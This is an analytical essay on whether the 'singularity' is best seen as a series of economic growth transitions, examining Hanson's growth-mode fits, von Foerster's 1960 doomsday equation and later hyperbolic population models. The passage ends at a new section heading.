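# The singularity as a series of transitions, and how far their social effects can be predicted

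## What is a singularity, and why might there be several?

In writing about technology and long-run history, a singularity is a transition after which economic growth or social life departs sharply from earlier trends. Most people who use the word mean a single future event, the arrival of machines more intelligent than their makers. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, also count the spread of farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. They think another such transition may lie ahead and that the past ones are evidence about it.

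The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function has no ordinary value, for instance because it becomes infinite. Whether anything in economic history resembles this depends on the kind of growth.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it gains the same proportion. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 per cent a year, which doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and under exponential growth it never changes. Under hyperbolic growth it shrinks, so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Here are three quantities that all start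 at 1 and reach 2 after ten years:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| Years taken by the first three doublings | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 2.5 |

Nobody could tell the three curves apart from rough data in the first decade. After that, the hyperbolic curve rises much faster than the other two. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 20 years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 20, the date of its finite-time singularity.

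One equation covers all three cases. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, uses it for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = g·X^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly the existing stock feeds further growth. Growth is linear if φ is 0 and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which for a starting stock of 1 is 1/(g(φ − 1)). The hyperbolic column uses φ = 2 and g = 0.05, so X becomes infinite in year 20. With the same g and φ = 1.1, X still becomes infinite, but in year 200.

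Growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Sandberg works through an example from models by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the proportional growth rate rises with the logarithm of the stock. If the rate rises with the square of the logarithm instead, the stock becomes infinite at a finite date. Small changes in an assumption that nobody can measure well therefore determine whether a model contains a finite-time singularity.

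No real economy can become infinite, but Sandberg does not think this disqualifies the models. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also yield infinities, which physicists take to mark the limits of where the theories apply. Similarly, a finite-time singularity in a growth curve means that something outside the model must intervene before that date. This could be a new kind of growth or a slowdown.

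A pure exponential has no such date, nor any point at which it "takes off", though charts often seem to show one. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a fifty-year chart shows it climbing from 1 to 32 and appearing to turn upwards in the last decade or two. On a hundred-year chart, the scale runs to 1,024, the first fifty years lie flat along the bottom, and the upturn appears after about year 80. The bend comes from the scale of the chart. At every date the quantity is twice what it was ten years before, and on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same height, the curve is a straight line. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on Felten's post, wrote that an exponential "looks the same wherever you're standing". So an exponential trend, however fast, gives no reason to expect a singularity in one year more than another. A trend can give such a reason only if its doubling time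 changes.

Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the human population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, which means its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to 70. Christiano is right that growth has sped up over the long run, though he grants that output since 1950 has grown roughly exponentially, which is consistent with Felten's claim. His figures don't show whether the doubling time fell smoothly or in a few abrupt drops.

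### From Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

The American historian Henry Adams wrote about accelerating technology half a century before anyone is known to have called it a singularity. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) he measured progress by coal. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was close enough. He admitted that his rates for earlier centuries were guesses. For the eighteenth century he was willing to assume a doubling every fifty years or every twenty-five, because he cared only that readers accept the acceleration.

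He concluded that if the movement went on for one more generation, "it would require a new social mind". He expected the Americans of 2000 to face problems outside the range of any earlier society, and thought a teacher in 1900 had almost nothing to tell them.

Five years later Adams put dates on a series of transitions. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" one of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the end would come in about 2025.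 Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, rightly treat Adams as an overlooked forerunner of later writers on the singularity. But his rule cannot be a law of history, because its forecasts depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would last five years instead of about seventeen and a half. Adams left it to physicists to find better values.

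The technological sense of "singularity" comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology, and the changes it was making in how people live, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark is a single sentence, paraphrased from memory, and does not mention intelligent machines.

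Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the singularity to superhuman intelligence. The earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. (Vinge remembered using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel the year before.) Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Once it existed, it would drive progress much faster than people can. He thought that von Neumann had still been picturing "normal progress", which without superhuman minds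 would produce only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humankind and drew no parallel with the agricultural or industrial revolutions.

### Three things the word can mean

In his survey, Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" then in use and found that many writers mix several of them. Most of the meanings fall into three groups.

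The broadest sense of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and social life change with it. Adams's account fits this sense, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the idea's best-known advocate.

A narrower meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at such activities would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. In this meaning, the acceleration comes from machines improving on their own designs, and it need not start until the first such machine exists.

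The third meaning is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people living before it can foresee nothing, either because change is too fast or because minds greater than theirs are directing it, as Vinge supposed.

Each of these can occur without the others. Sandberg gives the example of machine ability that rises at a constant rate from a very low level. For a long time nobody notices the rise, because people are poor at telling one degree of low intelligence from another. Machine ability then passes through the rather narrow range of human ability, and people are surprised to be overtaken even though progress hasn't accelerated. The Industrial Revolution was the opposite case, since the pace of change increased enormously without any new kind of mind.

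The meanings of "singularity" also differ in what evidence can test them. Figures for past population and output can show whether growth has sped up. Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to develop from a process already visible in the historical record. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Statistics can eventually settle that claim if it means that economic growth has left its old trend, but not if it means that nobody can now see what comes next.

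### Singularities in the plural

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson defined a singularity as acceleration that marks "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by rapid and uneven change. He looked for such departures in the growth of the whole human economy and found long eras of fairly steady doubling, separated by short, drastic changes of pace. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, farming communities doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. He counts each switch from one era to the next as a singularity.

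The condition excludes most of what people call revolutions. Fire, writing, plastics and (as of 2008) computers do not meet it, because growth continued at its era's usual rate after they appeared. Hanson calls a transition sudden if it took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The switches to farming and industry were sudden in this sense, even though the first took a few millennia and the second a few centuries.

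Sandberg notes that Hanson's model is the only one in his survey with several singularities already in the past. If the singularity belongs to a class of events, forecasters can examine how long the earlier ones took, how much faster growth became, whether people at the time noticed, and which of their institutions lasted. If it is unique, they must reason from its supposed ingredients, which are how minds work and what better ones could do. Hanson calls the earlier cases some of the few concrete guides available, but adds that it would be foolish either to be confident that every pattern will continue or to ignore the patterns.

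Hanson is reasonably sure of only two past singularities, though, which would make the next one the third. He suggests two more, at the beginnings of eras in which brains and then protohuman populations grew, but calls them very speculative. To include them, he has to change what is growing, from economies to brains to the universe. Even the hunting era's doubling time comes from just two population estimates, about 10,000 protohumans at the start and 4 million people some two million years later, and the assumption that growth between them was steady. The article's opening, in which Hanson expects a change more dramatic than either farming or industry, is also stronger than he intended. He wrote on his blog that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come, and that it might be just as dramatic.

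A deeper doubt is whether the next event would belong in this class at all. A reader of the same blog post suggested that the evolution of human beings is the only earlier event that deserves the name, because it replaced the slow exchange of genes with the exchange of thoughts in words as the main source of improvement. Vinge makes a similar comparison. If the reader is right, farming and industry are poor guides to a world with new kinds of minds, since the same species did the thinking before and after both. Hanson would answer that machines no cleverer than people could cause the next jump in growth if they could do most of the mental work that people do. Such a jump would fit his class. But the objection still has some force, because Hanson sorts events by their effect on growth. That makes his comparison most useful for questions of pace, and much weaker for questions that depend on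 who or what makes the decisions.

Two questions follow. The first is whether the record of growth really contains separate transitions, or whether a few poorly supported estimates only make a smooth acceleration look like steps. The second is whether the pattern, if it is real, tells us anything about the social effects of the next transition. A good answer to the first question would not answer the second. Hanson estimates that the doubling time fell from 900 years to 15 in the Industrial Revolution, but someone who had known this in 1700 would still not have known who would own the factories, where people would live, or how they would be governed.

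## Was past growth a series of jumps?

The evidence for separate jumps comes largely from one curve-fitting study. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted a small set of growth modes, his term for eras of steady doubling, to an estimate of world output over two million years. Earlier writers had divided history into such periods, and a few had drawn exponential curves next to population data, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody had formally fitted the whole sequence. He revised the paper several times. Its best-known figures, from the May 2000 web version, are doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

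### Two million years in 54 numbers

Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long used population estimates to work out earlier output. He could do this because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, and at such low incomes output per head seems to have a simple linear relation to the rate of population growth.

Hanson adopted De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, De Long had relied on forty-year-old speculations by a single author. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates from research on human genetics, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points. He expressed each as the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence.

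Two of the 54 points cover more than 99 per cent of the period. They fit steady growth, with population doubling about every 220,000 years before the second point and about every 250,000 after it. But the data would look the same if population had repeatedly crashed and recovered between the points. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the evidence in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, guesses that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before farming.

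The later figures are better, though still rough. In the discussion of his review, Garfinkel called the population figures for 1500 to 1800 "guesstimates" for most of the world, and recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. Because De Long inferred early output from population, any errors in the population figures carry over into his output estimates.

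### Adding exponentials together

Hanson first tried the simplest way of combining growth modes, which is to add them up:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

W is world output at time t, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each A is that mode's size at the starting date. Each term grows at its own constant rate, but total growth can speed up abruptly when a faster-growing term overtakes the rest. Suppose an economy of size 1,000 doubles every 100 years, and a new sector of size 1 within it doubles every 10. After a century, the old part of the economy has reached 2,000 and the new sector 1,024. Fifty years later, they are at about 2,800 and 32,800.

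This matches Hanson's view of growth, in which many things within an economy grow faster than the whole, but nearly all of them slow down when the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one keeps growing at the same rate and raises the whole economy's growth to that rate.

The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. With four terms, the sum fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data, so the close fit shows that the sum is flexible enough to follow De Long's estimates, but it is much weaker evidence that the sum describes what happened.

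The four terms are hunting, farming, industry and a mode with a doubling time of 58 years that became the largest term in 1730. Hanson could not say what the 58-year mode was. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum of two exponentials allows. When he left it out, the fit was visibly much worse.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, also implies that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors. Hanson's industrial term doubles every 15 years and equaled a few billion subsistence incomes around 1903. Extrapolated back to the year 1000, it equals a few billionths of one person's subsistence income. A real industrial economy must have started at some point, but the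 formula has no starting date for it.

### How sharply one mode replaces another

To get rid of the 58-year mode, Hanson replaced the plain sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. They ordinarily use it to describe how easily one input to production can take the place of another. For two modes of size x and y it is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The parameter a sets how abruptly one mode replaces the other. If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C nearly equals the larger of the two, and growth switches to the new rate almost at once. As a falls towards 0, the switch takes longer. At any moment, the growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted in proportion to x^a and y^a.

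The CES model needs only three modes. It has eight adjustable parameters, the same number as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, CES | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
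| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The best value of a for the switch to farming was 2.4, which makes that switch sharp. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life displaced the other. The value for the switch to industry was only 0.094. He suggests that farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farming.

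The date of 2020 is harder to explain. The computer scientist Hal Finney told Hanson in March 2000 that he had at first taken the date in an earlier draft, 2019, for a typing error. But the model does imply that the farming mode was still the larger one at the end of the twentieth century. Hanson admits that "farming" must therefore include much of the economy that has nothing to do with farms.

The low value of a also means that the 6.3-year doubling time is a limit that world growth has never come near. With a at 0.094, the weight of industry relative to farming doubles only about every 67 years, so in 2000 the model has the economy growing at a mixture of the farming and industrial rates and doubling about every 14 years. Its doubling time would not fall to 7 years until about 2230. The 6.3-year figure also depends on the assumption that a single a describes the whole transition. The 15-year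 figure at least resembles measured growth.

### Testing the fits on later growth

Hanson tested the two models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. World output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth, but the CES model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold. The CES model's estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it predicted that industry would overtake the older economy in about 2060. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

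The result for the sum counts somewhat in the model's favor. A 58-year doubling time would have produced only about threefold growth over the century, so the data up to 1900 must already have contained signs of a faster mode. But the industrial transition was well over a century old by 1900. The test shows that the model could follow a transition already in progress, which is much easier than forecasting one that has not begun.

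The four-term sum and the CES model both overestimate growth since Hanson wrote. Roodman notes that gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. The four-term sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 over that period, and the CES model about 2.7. The CES model also has growth speeding up throughout this century, which has not happened so far. Two decades is a short time, but this is evidence against a doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial economy.

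Hanson never specified how random shocks enter his models. Roodman pointed out, in a comment on Garfinkel's review, that every curve fits if the model's error term can absorb any discrepancy. To say that one curve is better than another, a statistician has to assume something about the errors, usually that each is independent of the last, and then check that assumption. Hanson reports that the main errors in his four-term sum are fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors at neighbouring dates are related. His 54 points therefore contain less information than 54 independent observations would.

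### Are the steps real?

World totals are too uncertain to settle whether growth came in steps. In the same discussion, Christiano showed how much the answer depends on the figure for AD 1. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced 13,000-fold growth, far more than any estimate allows, so growth would have to have sped up within the farming era. But if the AD 1 figure is 50 per cent off and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which he finds much more plausible.

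Hanson's models are also consistent with the first case. By his CES estimates, the farming economy was about a fiftieth the size of the hunting economy in 10,000 BC, so it could have doubled every 909 years for a long time before it noticeably affected the total. This agrees with evidence that farming populations grew for several millennia before they became the majority.

Looking beyond the growth statistics, Garfinkel thinks the eras differ too much for one smooth process to be the obvious default. Before industrialisation, most production was agricultural, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, goods and news travelled at the speed of wind or horses, and organised research contributed almost nothing. Christiano replied that a long list of causes weakens the case for a jump. If seven things affect growth and each changes at a different time, their combined effect should change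 smoothly. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why, and that historians often describe one change as setting off the next.

Christiano is more willing to accept a jump at the beginning of farming, because there is a simple mechanism for it. The food people grow can increase at its own rate until it exceeds the food they find. For industry, he sees too many competing explanations and finds none compelling. But the data on farming are worse than the data on industry, and the transition to industry was so gradual that Hanson needed either an unexplained mode or a very low value of *a* to fit it.

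Whether steady growth looks normal depends on how one measures time. Measured in years, the transitions are brief interruptions. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano instead measures history in doublings of the economy, and finds that about half of it belongs to the rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

### From past modes to the next one

If the modes are real, Hanson still needs something about them that stays roughly constant to forecast another, and their length in years does not. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. In either case, the number of doublings matters more than the number of years. Hanson therefore assumes that the number of doublings in each mode, and the factor by which growth speeds up between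 modes, are drawn from distributions that do not change over time. He can then treat past values as a sample of what may come next.

In the CES model, the doubling time has fallen by a factor of about 150 to 240 at each change, including the earlier change from growing animal brains to growing human populations. Dividing the latest doubling time, 6.3 years, by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

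The four-term sum gives a much less precise estimate of the next doubling time, which could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two longer times come from the 58-year mode. If that mode is real, growth since the farming era has sped up in two smaller jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next jump could be just as small. The two-week doubling time therefore depends on treating the Industrial Revolution as one slow transition between two modes.

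Hanson's forecast changed between 1998 and 2000. In June 1998 he wrote on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that a new growth mode might arrive within 50 years and double the economy in one month to four years. In the web version of May 2000, he gave a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years" and found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of the October 2000 version, he changed weeks to days but wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode.

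In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Robin Hanson gave the range most often repeated since. He wrote that growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times, and that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But 15 years is about 780 weeks. Dividing that by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives 13, so the range should have been three weeks to three months.

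The published forecast of a doubling time of "a week to a month" roughly follows from the CES model's 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. But the forecast seems to combine that figure with a speed-up calculated from a different one. The factor of 60 is the ratio of farming's 900-year doubling time to 15 years for industry. If industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, the speed-up from farming was about 144-fold, and the range narrows to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. With 15 years, a 60-fold speed-up gives a doubling time of three months, so the slow end of the published range was too fast by a factor of about three. Growth would still be dramatic, since an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year.

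In the same article, Hanson estimated that if such a change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. It might grow a million-fold within two more years.

### What happens after the next mode

If past modes are a reason to expect another, they are also a reason to expect one after that. Suppose that each mode lasts nine doublings and is 100 times as fast as the one before, starting from a 15-year doubling time:

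| Mode | Doubling time | Time taken by nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 15 years | 135 years |
| First new mode | 55 days | 16 months |
| Second new mode | 13 hours | 5 days |
| Third new mode | 8 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Fourth new mode | 5 seconds | 43 seconds |

The first new mode takes up nearly all the time there is. For modes of n doublings, a present doubling time T and a constant speed-up k, all the modes after industry together last

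nT/k + nT/k² + nT/k³ + … = nT/(k − 1)

With n = 9, T = 15 years and k = 100, the total is 1.36 years. Infinitely many modes fit into that time, and output grows 512-fold in each. The series therefore reaches a singularity in finite time, even though each mode has ordinary exponential growth. Roodman also notes that a cascade of Hanson's revolutions would end in a singularity. Any constant speed-up factor above 1 also produces a singularity, though a smaller factor delays it.

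Hanson calls it "quite unreasonable" to expect an infinite series of this kind, and thinks growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition at most. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on his blog, he extends the pattern by one step and says that the next mode would last only "a year or so before something else changes". Limits of some kind must end the series, but the growth record doesn't show whether they would take effect after five more modes, after one, or before the next begins. Anyone who accepts the next mode but rejects the rest needs evidence about the limits themselves, and curves fitted to past output can't provide it.

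Another possibility is that the jumps get smaller. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to constant factors because they lead to a mathematical singularity. It proposes that each factor is about a quarter of the last, so 250 for farming and 60 for industry would be followed by 15 for the next transition. The economy would then double about once a year. As evidence, the post notes that the number of scientific papers was doubling every 15 years in the eighteenth century, long before the whole economy was, and that computing now improves with a doubling time of about a year.

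Quartering the factor each time would soon take it below 1, and growth would slow down. The post's preferred series therefore levels off at 1. If the excess over 1 shrinks by three-quarters at each step, the factors after industry are about 17, 5, 2, 1.2 and so on, and the doubling time settles at about 25 days. Growth would then be extremely fast, but the modes would no longer all fit into a finite time, so there would be no finite-time singularity.

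Two past jumps are too few to show which of these series is right. The apparent decline from 250 to 60 also depends on the choice of model. In the CES fit, the factors are about 246 and 144, and if they kept falling in the same proportion, the next would be about 84. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by 84 gives a new doubling time of about four weeks instead of a year.

### How much two transitions can show

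In a LessWrong comment collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Brian Holtz asked how two transitions in all of human history could establish a coherent series governed by a simple formula. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that a forecast needs some model. Erdil is right that steady growth is also an assumption, but his reply justifies only giving another transition some probability, not the precision of Hanson's numbers.

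With only two human transitions as data, the predicted range for the next speed-up should be wide. In the CES model, those transitions sped up growth about 240 and 150 times. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a normal distribution, the standard 90 per cent prediction interval for the next one is about 13 to 2,700 times. Starting from 6.3 years, the next doubling time could be anything from six months to less than a day. A similar calculation for the number of doublings in a mode, using the past values of 8.9 and 7.6, gives a range of about 1 to 15. Hanson's estimates of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks are close together because there are only two of them, and two numbers are often similar by chance.

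Hanson's method would have done fairly well on the one occasion when it could have been useful. Someone in 1700 with the figures from his four-term sum would have known of one completed human mode, hunting, which lasted 8.7 doublings. If farming had lasted as many, it would have ended in about 2780. The change came around 1730, a thousand years earlier, but that is an error of little more than one doubling, which today would take about twenty years. Extrapolating from the earlier speed-ups would have given a new doubling time of three to six years, while the four-term sum puts it at 15. So the method would have predicted a huge acceleration but overstated the new growth rate by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Nobody in 1700 had the figures, though, and a single success could easily be luck.

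The model's record is worse for the current mode. When Hanson published the CES estimates in 2000, the dates they implied for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, as had 1963, one of the dates from the four-term sum. He explained that industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming, although in the CES model it was not yet the larger part of the economy. In 2008 he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and wrote that "we seem already overdue for another transition". Another reading is that modes vary in length more than two examples could reveal, and each further doubling without a transition makes this more likely.

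The later dates depend on which cases Hanson includes. If he includes the growth of animal brains, which went through about 16 doublings, the CES date moves from 1996 to 2072. If he counts only the doublings of a mode's own term after it has become the largest, hunting and farming give 2075 and 2067, and brains give 2120. The 2008 article gives "around 2075", based on the comparison with brains. That means six doublings in the 67 years from 2008, or one every 11 years. The world economy has grown more slowly than that. At its 2000 to 2019 rate of one doubling every 19 years, six doublings from 2008 would take until about 2122.

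In *Outside view as conversation-halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He was criticizing the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. Hanson compares self-improving AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would compare it, if he had to, with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, which leads to a far more drastic forecast. Whatever happened, people could claim afterwards that the comparison that fit had been the right one all along. Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides this projection, and that the best comparisons use features whose value is already widely known. Economic growth is such a feature, but using it does not give him more cases.

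## Do other curves fit the same history?

Hanson describes the enormous speedup in historical growth as a series of growth modes, but an older description uses a single accelerating curve. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

### A growth rate that rises with population

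The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began from the common observation that crowding slows the growth of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their number levels off. They thought people might be different because people can communicate and so form coalitions. A population that cooperates closely enough is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play it better. Growth would then speed up as numbers rose.

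In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population N, so that

dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant. The finite date appears when one rewrites the equation for 1/N:

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date. If that date is t₀, then N = C/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀. This is hyperbolic growth, the case φ = 2 in Sandberg's equation.

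Von Foerster and colleagues used a slightly more general formula, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, very close to the simple case of k = 1. K was 179 billion, and the typical error was about 7 per cent. The date t₀ was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026) for the Newsweek article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit only placed the singularity between 2021 and 2032.

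The paper also estimated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula could describe at most one stretch of the past, though, because it puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago. The paper remarked that not even astronomers had proposed a universe that old.

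Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady, and they listed heavy taxes on families with more than two children among the methods others had suggested. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act. Rocha also reads the paper as arguing that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. That reading is generous, since the paper treats regulation as something people would have to set up, with extraordinary difficulty.

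### How population left the curve

The formula did well for about thirty years after publication and then failed completely.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |

Experts disagree about when the failure began. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), says the model fits the data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. The dates differ partly because a curve can match the number of people while missing their rate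 of growth. Actual growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's growth rate kept rising. The real population had started above the curve, so the two crossed in the early 1990s. The formula therefore looked most accurate when its growth rate was already about twice the true one.

Ediev adds that nobody could have expected the formula to work as a forecast, because human fertility has biological limits. Even with a very high birth rate of 50 per 1,000 people a year and no deaths, a population would grow by only 5 per cent a year. The formula gives faster growth than that for every year since 2007. Ediev explains the earlier acceleration mainly by falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survived, further falls in child mortality could not speed up growth much. People then had fewer children, as the peoplo-stat was meant to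 make them do. Surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used newer data to re-examine growth further into the past. He plotted 1/population against time, so that hyperbolic growth would appear as a straight line falling towards zero. The line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gently, along a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year quadrupled, and population began to follow a much steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. After 2000, population fell below that curve.

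The physicist Yakovenko favours hyperbolic curves, but he needs two of them to cover the past, with a break around 1700, near the start of the Industrial Revolution. He attributes the break to industry and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population for the next three centuries. This is good evidence that the two grew together, but weaker evidence about which drove the other.

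In place of the singularity, Yakovenko predicts a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The formula for this is

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The added 32² keeps the denominator from reaching zero. It also makes the curve symmetrical around 2030, so it gives the same population, 5.8 billion, for 1998 and 2062. Nothing about births or deaths supports this symmetry. The curve's peak of 8.23 billion already looks too low, since the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by a little under 1 per cent a year, fast enough to pass that peak by about 2026. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

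Yakovenko also organised a conference in Vienna for von Foerster's date. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* announced a two-day discussion of the "sense and nonsense" of such predictions and of how societies could adapt to a population peak. Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026), a same-day summary of Austrian reporting, lists ageing, pensions, health care and education among the subjects but mentions no joint conclusion.

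### More people, more ideas

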